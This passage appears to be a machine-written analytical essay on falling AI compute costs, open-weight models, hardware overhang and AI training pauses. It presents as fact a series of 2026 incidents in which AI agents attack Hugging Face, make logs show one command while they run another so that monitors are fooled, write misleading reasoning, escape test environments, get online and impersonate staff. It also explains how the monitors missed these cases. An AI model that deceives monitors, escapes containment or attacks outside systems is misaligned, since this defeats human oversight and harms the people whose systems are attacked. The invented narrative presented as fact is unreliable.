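Automatic shutdown also depends on monitors getting accurate information. In July, agents learned to make the record show one command while they ran another. METR found this in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. All the cases it saw were small tests, but its AI classifiers missed some that its researchers later found. A model's written reasoning can also mislead monitors. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has acknowledged that it does not always accurately reflect the model's motives, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new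 AI safety monitoring*.

### The falling price of a given ability

All of these safeguards rely on a company that runs the model and wants to stop it when something goes wrong. People who run models on their own hardware may not monitor them at all, and how many people can afford to run them this way depends on the price of the hardware.

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) repeats Epoch AI's most striking example. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 model cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a science exam, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for about 0.04 cents a question. This 725-fold fall far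 exceeds the 47-fold fall that the average rate would give over 18 months.

Better chips account for only a small part of the average fall. If hardware price-performance improves by 35% to 49% a year, its share on a logarithmic scale is between

ln 1.35 / ln 13 ≈ 12%

ln 1.49 / ln 13 ≈ 16%

Roodman and Bye (2026) reach a similar result using a different method in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They find that the price of AI performance falls six times as fast as the price of compute, which would mean hardware accounts for about 17% of the decline. Most of the rest comes from smaller models that match larger ones, and from better training and software.

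Hardware's share of the fall in cost could be higher for AI agents. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its total arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Arithmetic capacity, counted in FLOP/s, doesn't reflect the faster memory and links of newer chips. If buyers got the same extra factor of 1.8 (4.6 divided by 2.6) for each dollar, hardware would account for 34% to 38% of the fall in cost. Hardware also contributes indirectly, because researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better methods.

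Suppose an attack by hundreds of agents would cost $1 million in computing today. If that cost fell as fast as the cost of reaching a given test score, the attack would cost about $5,900 in two years. If only hardware improved, with performance per dollar rising 49% a year, it would still cost about $450,000.

Nobody knows whether attacks get cheaper at the same rate as exam answers, and the rates vary widely even among exams. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one analysis in which costs fell 10- to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. In another, the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only 3.2-fold on a second. Epoch AI's figure is also for a fixed level of performance. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) notes that it does not measure average prices, so customers who always buy the newest model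 may not see their bills fall.

### From a data centre to a gaming PC

Epoch AI's latest estimate, from 2025, was that the best open-weight models able to run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. Larger open-weight models are closer to the frontier but need much more memory. A top gaming card has 32 gigabytes, enough for 64 billion parameters at 4 bits each if it stores nothing else.

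In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI concluded that Astra, with suitable tools, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. If the one-year lag applies to this ability, someone could run a comparable model on a gaming PC by about September 2027.

That date could easily be too early. Epoch AI based its estimate on exam questions, an index of test scores and users' ratings of answers. A small model can do well on those and still fail at a task that takes days. Long tasks also need memory for working data, and memory is scarce on a gaming card. The agents in July had enormous budgets and one another's help.

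A single PC could not reproduce their numbers either. If it generates 2,000 tokens a second in total, running 1,200 agents at 100 tokens a second each would take

1,200 × 100 / 2,000 = 60 PCs

A criminal group could buy, rent or hijack that many. With PCs five times as fast, it would need only 12. Better algorithms are the main reason an ability becomes available on a small machine, while hardware largely determines how many copies an attacker can run. Stewart's upper estimate in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) is that the world could soon run nearly 2 billion AI agents, if they all used cheap models.

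### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

After the July incident, OpenAI quarantined the parameters of the model mainly responsible. It could do this because the model was on its own computers. The publisher of an open-weight model loses that option once it releases the model.

A trained model is a file, and every copy works as well as the original. A 400-gigabyte model fits on an ordinary hard drive. Over a connection of one gigabit a second, the download takes

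400 × 8 / 1 = 3,200 seconds

or a little under an hour. If the publisher later discovers that the model can do something dangerous, it can remove the file from its website and withdraw the licence. Neither step deletes the copies that people already have, and the publisher usually has no record of where they are.

A built-in off-switch wouldn't help much, because users control the computer and can change the software. They can also retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The publisher can offer a safer version, but people who want to misuse the model have no reason to install it.

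Proposed shutdown laws have the same weakness. Stan describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran that would let the US homeland security secretary order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous AI system. The government could send such an order to OpenAI, but to stop a downloaded model it would first have to find each person running it. Experts doubt that a kill switch would be enough even for the big companies, whose models run in many data centres that they may not fully control.

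For the same reason, a capable AI system that copied itself, or another model, to outside computers would be much harder to stop than the agents in July. Those agents ran commands on other companies' machines, but their models still ran on OpenAI's hardware. Cheaper and faster consumer computers would increase the number of places an escaped model could run.

### What defenders get from cheap compute

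Everything that makes an attack cheaper also makes it cheaper to look for flaws, write fixes and watch for intruders. Tabarrok argues that open-weight models are less of a threat than they appear, because frontier models are better and are getting cheaper at every level of performance. A defender who can afford the best model is several months ahead of an attacker using a free one. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models, and already uses its models to test the barriers around its research.

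Defenders are also using models from outside the leading American companies. Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety* lists a report that Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to defend itself against the July attack.

The lead is worth less when people are slow to act on what the defender finds. Suppose users take 14 days to install a fix after a software company publishes it. If attackers need seven days to study the fix and work out an attack on the flaw it reveals, users are exposed for the other seven. If AI cuts the attackers' time to an hour, users are exposed for almost 14 days. Faster chips help the company find the flaw before anyone else does, but they don't get the fix installed sooner, so a hospital that is slow to install updates would benefit more from automatic updates than from a better model.

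So far, the public data are fairly reassuring. According to *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI examined whether better AI hacking was affecting people's lives and found that cyber incidents had stayed flat since Anthropic released Fable 5. The data cover a short period, though, and attackers may need time to adopt new tools. Victims also don't notice or report every intrusion.

Evidence from inside the AI industry is more worrying. Britain's AI Security Institute found 19 instances of Anthropic's Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempting attacks, according to another report that Constellation Research lists. In October 2026, agents in another company's alignment evaluation tried to exploit Epoch AI's website and impersonated Epoch AI's staff, but got no private data. An investigator of the July attack argues in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a major warning and might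 be the last one.

Safety research needs compute too. METR's team had six days to study about 1,300 very long transcripts, far too many to read, so it gave much of the work to AI agents that were often unreliable. The analysis used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free. If the cost fell 13-fold in a year, the same analysis would then cost about $31,000, which a university group could afford.

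Constant monitoring benefits less from cheaper hardware. OpenAI estimates that its monitors use roughly 20% as much compute as the inference they monitor, so with a fixed budget it gets about 83% as much work from its agents as it would without monitoring. Cheaper chips lower the cost of monitoring but not the 20% overhead, and a company in a race may still want to use the other 17% for more agent work.

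Cheap compute for monitoring doesn't help if a company leaves its monitors off. In July, OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it was not running them on the ExploitGym evaluations. When it later ran the current version of these monitors on the records, it found that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

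## Pausing AI development while chips keep improving

OpenAI interrupted the training of its most capable models twice in 2026 to improve its safeguards. Chip factories kept running, so OpenAI had slightly more hardware when it resumed. After a pause of several years, developers could have far more, and they might then make the delayed progress in a single jump. Researchers use the term "hardware overhang" for capacity that developers could use at once.

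In 2012, before large language models, the researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon described a "computing overhang", in which computers get cheaper for years while nobody can work out how to program general intelligence. Once someone succeeds, large amounts of cheap hardware are available to run the program, and its copies could soon outnumber people.

### Why Bostrom thinks faster hardware is bad

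In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom concludes that faster hardware progress is probably bad, partly because of overhang. Katja Grace summarises his reasons in *Superintelligence 27*, a guide to the chapter.

Better hardware brings machine intelligence sooner, which leaves less time to learn how to control it. It also lets developers program a task without understanding how it works, because a very fast computer can try millions of possibilities and keep whatever scores well. A system found this way may work without anybody knowing why, so its behaviour is harder to predict.

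Cheap hardware also gives small projects a better chance, and Bostrom expects them to care less about safety. Cheap hardware also makes a large hardware overhang more likely, which would speed up the transition from roughly human ability to far greater ability. People would then have less time to respond and less chance of limiting the AI's access to hardware.

Bostrom sees one advantage in a fast transition. It makes a "singleton" more likely, meaning a single power at the top of the world order that can stop rivals from challenging it. If the leading project is six months ahead and the transition takes two months, it will finish before anyone else begins. If the transition takes two years, others will start before the leader is done. A singleton could end an arms race, but that helps little if the leading project is careless or has lost control of its AI.

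Bostrom also recognises that hardware made the internet possible, but he thinks existing computers are good enough for most of what would help people deliberate. Kenzi Amodei, whose objections Grace reports, thinks people in the 1800s could have made the same mistake about their machines. The balance changes for anyone who cares mainly about people alive today, since advanced technology might save some of them.

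### How the argument has held up

Bostrom was right that hardware would bring AI forward, since deep networks took off only when people could train them on GPUs.

He was also largely right about brute force, since training finds a model's parameters without anyone having to understand them. Before the July attack, training had rewarded OpenAI's models for probing the limits of their test environment. Researchers have also improved their methods, and Epoch AI estimates that algorithms progress faster than hardware. But most of those improvements get more capability from the same amount of computation and don't help anyone predict what a model will do.

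A few very large and closely watched companies, rather than small projects, still lead the frontier. At constant budgets, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's money is about three years behind. Bostrom's concern applies better to these smaller developers, once they can afford a model that is already dangerous. Being large hasn't guaranteed that a company is careful, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

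The prediction of a large overhang has been the least accurate so far. Muehlhauser and Salamon pictured ample hardware already existing when the right program was written, but developers have bought almost every chip they could get, and Anthropic has paid extra for more. Some slack remains, because if the five leading developers use 25% to 40% of the world's AI compute, taking the rest would multiply their share by 2.5 to 4. At the recent fivefold yearly growth in training compute, that equals only seven to ten months of growth, and everyone else's AI services would have to shut down. A breakthrough in software could still let existing chips do much more.

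A long pause could create the idle training capacity that has so far failed to appear.

### Three years without frontier training

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines an overhang as the extent to which leading labs could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to, especially by using more training compute. This definition suits a pause better than the one from 2012.

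Suppose that governments ban frontier training for three years and then lift the ban. If the world's AI computing capacity keeps tripling every year, roughly as it did in 2025, it grows by a factor of

3 × 3 × 3 = 27

A developer with the same share of that capacity could go from a training run like Grok 4's, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, to one of about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP. With 2.6-fold growth, Epoch AI's more recent figure, the run could be 18 times larger than Grok 4's.

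Now suppose that spending on chips stays flat and only price-performance improves, doubling every 2.5 years. After three years, a dollar buys

2^(3/2.5) ≈ 2.3 times as much

The stock of chips still grows by more than that, because buyers add new chips to the ones they have. When capacity triples in a year, two-thirds of it is less than a year old. If buyers spend the same amount again in each of the next three years, on chips that improve 1.32-fold a year, capacity reaches

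1 + 0.67 × (1.32 + 1.32² + 1.32³) ≈ 4.6 times its starting level

if no chips wear out. The last column of the table gives the time that frontier training would normally take to grow by the same factor, at five times a year.

| Chips during the pause | Possible size of the next run | Equivalent normal growth |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity triples every year | 27 times the last one | 2.0 years |
| Spending stays flat | 4.6 times | 11 months |
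| Nobody buys chips, but designs improve | 2.3 times, for the same money | 6 months |

Even in the top row, the ban would have delayed the frontier by about a year, because after three years developers would be where two years of ordinary growth would have taken them. But after a pause, a developer might go straight to the largest model, skipping the several smaller ones that developers would normally have trained over those two years. People could have discovered new dangers in one of those models before anybody trained the next.

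Algorithms could also improve during the ban. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents already produce more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers work, and a ban on training wouldn't necessarily stop them. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, they would add another factor of 27, bringing the jump in effective compute to about 730-fold. That equals 2.4 years of normal progress in hardware use and algorithms together. A strict ban would slow this research, because many of the experiments are training runs.

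### Would anyone still build the chips?

The size of the overhang depends mostly on whether demand for chips continues during the pause. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that it might not. Hardware progress depends on research, new factories and other inputs, all of which respond to demand from AI labs. Chipmakers expanded so cautiously during an earlier boom that chips ran short. If they lost their largest customers, they might invest even less, so the post predicts no sharp jump after a pause.

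A commenter on *Against “argument from overhang risk”* draws the opposite conclusion from the shortage. In the commenter's example, Nvidia releases three new generations of gaming card during a three-year pause, each four times as good at inference as the last, so a billion dollars buys 4³ = 64 times as much inference. That figure is much too high. Nvidia has been releasing a new generation of gaming cards about every two years, so three would take about six years. Epoch AI's estimates for AI hardware give a factor of 2.3 to 3.3 over three years.

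A better reason to expect demand to continue is that existing models already earn money. Customers would still pay for inference during a ban on training. Anthropic spent about 73% of its compute on research and development in the first half of 2026. If the five leading developers all had that mix, used 40% of the world's AI compute, and stopped all of their research, demand would fall by

0.73 × 0.40 ≈ 29%

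If the remaining demand kept tripling every year, it would make up the loss in about four months. A ban on frontier training alone would have a smaller effect, because final training runs are probably a small part of research compute.

Demand might not keep tripling without better models to attract customers. Investors are also paying for growth they expect years from now, and a ban would make them doubt that growth. But contracts with minimum payments, like Anthropic's with its cloud suppliers, would support chip sales through a short pause, though in a long one Anthropic might lose the revenue it needs to make those payments.

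The size of the overhang also depends on the kind of chip. Developers can move GPUs and TPUs from inference to training when a ban ends, but OpenAI's Jalapeño does only inference. If developers spent three years buying chips like that, the overhang would be smaller than total capacity suggests. Those chips could still generate the practice attempts that reinforcement learning needs, though.

If the capacity didn't exist yet, developers would need time to build it. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between starting a project and using it, so a 27-fold increase would add about 1.4 years. Investors also prefer to see what some capacity earns before deciding whether to pay for more. The sudden jump is therefore most likely if inference customers have already paid for the data centres.

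### Looking for precedents

In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* (December 2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for similar jumps after restrictions on other technologies and found none. That should make people less confident that a pause on AI would end in a jump, but the comparison has a weakness. A commenter on the AI Impacts blog pointed out that progress in most technologies is limited by research on the technology itself, so little potential progress builds up while that research is stopped. Progress in AI may be limited by compute, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause.

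Navies between the world wars may be an exception. Treaties limited the great powers' warships, and the tonnage figures that Heninger later discussed in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* seem to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other powers. This is weak evidence, because a country preparing for a world war would build ships quickly even if no treaty had held it back.

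### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August 2026. For two weeks, it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research systems against attack and extended its monitoring. It cited the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities. After the two weeks, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and used smaller runs to test its safeguards. Work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

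The other pause followed the incident of 20 September, when an agent got online. OpenAI says the pause lasted from that day to 1 October. It covered training, evaluation and any inference with tools on the newest models, but ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept running (Beijing Business Today, 2026, *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*). OpenAI decided not to restart the run in question and to begin a new one with more alignment training. Over the summer, Anthropic had also paused non-essential training after its own models got out of test environments, and it moved about 150 engineers to safety and reliability work.

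These pauses were far too short to create a noticeable overhang. If capacity triples every year, then in 11 days it grows by a factor of

3^(11/365) ≈ 1.03

or about 3%. In two weeks it grows by 4%. The delayed run is a better example of overhang on a small scale, since OpenAI could presumably start it as soon as its safeguards were ready.

The pauses do support the argument about inference. OpenAI stopped its most dangerous work but still had paying customers to serve, so it had little reason to cancel chip orders. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expects to "hit pause" again. Several short pauses with training in between would also leave much less hardware unused than a single long pause.

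### Limiting the chips as well

If the danger comes from unused chips, a pause could cover chips too. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent dangerous training by restricting access to compute. It includes hardware-enabled mechanisms, tracking of chips through the supply chain, and caps on production.

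A production cap would shrink the overhang but not remove it. If factories kept making each year exactly what they made in the year before the pause, with no better designs, capacity would still triple in three years:

1 + 3 × 0.67 ≈ 3

Stopping chip production would hold computing capacity at its present level, but research would continue, and developers could buy better chips when the ban ended. Some people therefore argue that a pause must also cover new factories and manufacturing research. They also worry that China, which is behind in chips, could use a pause on training to catch up.

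A three-year pause probably wouldn't give Huawei enough time to catch up with Nvidia, since Epoch AI doesn't expect it to do so this decade. But a freeze on hardware research would preserve the American lead in chips, so China would have a reason to refuse one.

A ban on hardware research would also affect much more than AI, because the same factories and machines make chips for phones, cars and medical equipment, which all benefit from better transistors. Even a cap on only AI chips would make inference more expensive for everyone, including people who use it to monitor AI agents or investigate incidents.

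A pause could hurt safety research in another way. Nora Belrose argues in *AI pause will likely backfire* that researchers who studied alignment before they had modern models to work on learned very little of use, and she expects a pause to recreate that situation. The objection is weaker now than in 2023, when Belrose made it, because today's models already deceive people and break out of test environments, which gives researchers plenty to study. But if new kinds of behaviour appear only in larger models, the objection would grow stronger the longer a pause lasted.

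Limits on chip production should be easier to enforce than limits on training. An advanced factory takes years to build and needs machines from ASML, so a government would struggle to hide one. Existing chips are much harder to control, because there are millions of them and some have been smuggled. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

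An overhang also makes a pause less stable, because the reward for leaving it keeps growing. If compute capacity triples every year, a country that breaks the agreement after one year can immediately train a model with three times as much compute as the last one. After three years, it can use 27 times as much. Its rivals know this and have to decide whether to leave first. A cap on chip production weakens the temptation to leave, which is probably the best argument for including chips in an agreement.

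The political prospects for a pause are not promising. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people at AI companies called for an international framework that could slow frontier development (Hsiao 2026, *AI researchers urge international safeguards*). President Trump rejected a slowdown in September because he wants the United States to stay ahead of China. The executive who had proposed the slowdown conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might be out of reach (Hsiao 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*).

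Dario Amodei would support a pause only if it were global, verifiable and included China, according to Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. He doubts that such a halt would last. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reports that he prefers measures that slow development, including national rules and controls on chip exports. Slowing development has an advantage over halting it, because developers keep using new hardware as it arrives and have less in reserve. But export controls slow development only in the countries they target.

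In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, have proposed a different arrangement, in which labs would agree on limits to how far AI can exceed human abilities and put safeguards in place before each step up. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI says that its own pause hurt its competitive position and that a lab holding back alone can fall behind.

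Steps like these could also limit the jump after a long pause. If each step allowed three times as much training compute as the last, labs would need three steps to use a 27-fold overhang, and they would have to show that their safeguards worked before each one. They would still have the hardware for the largest run, so the arrangement would depend on every lab keeping to the limit. OpenAI hasn't yet said where the first limit should be or what a lab would have to do to exceed it.
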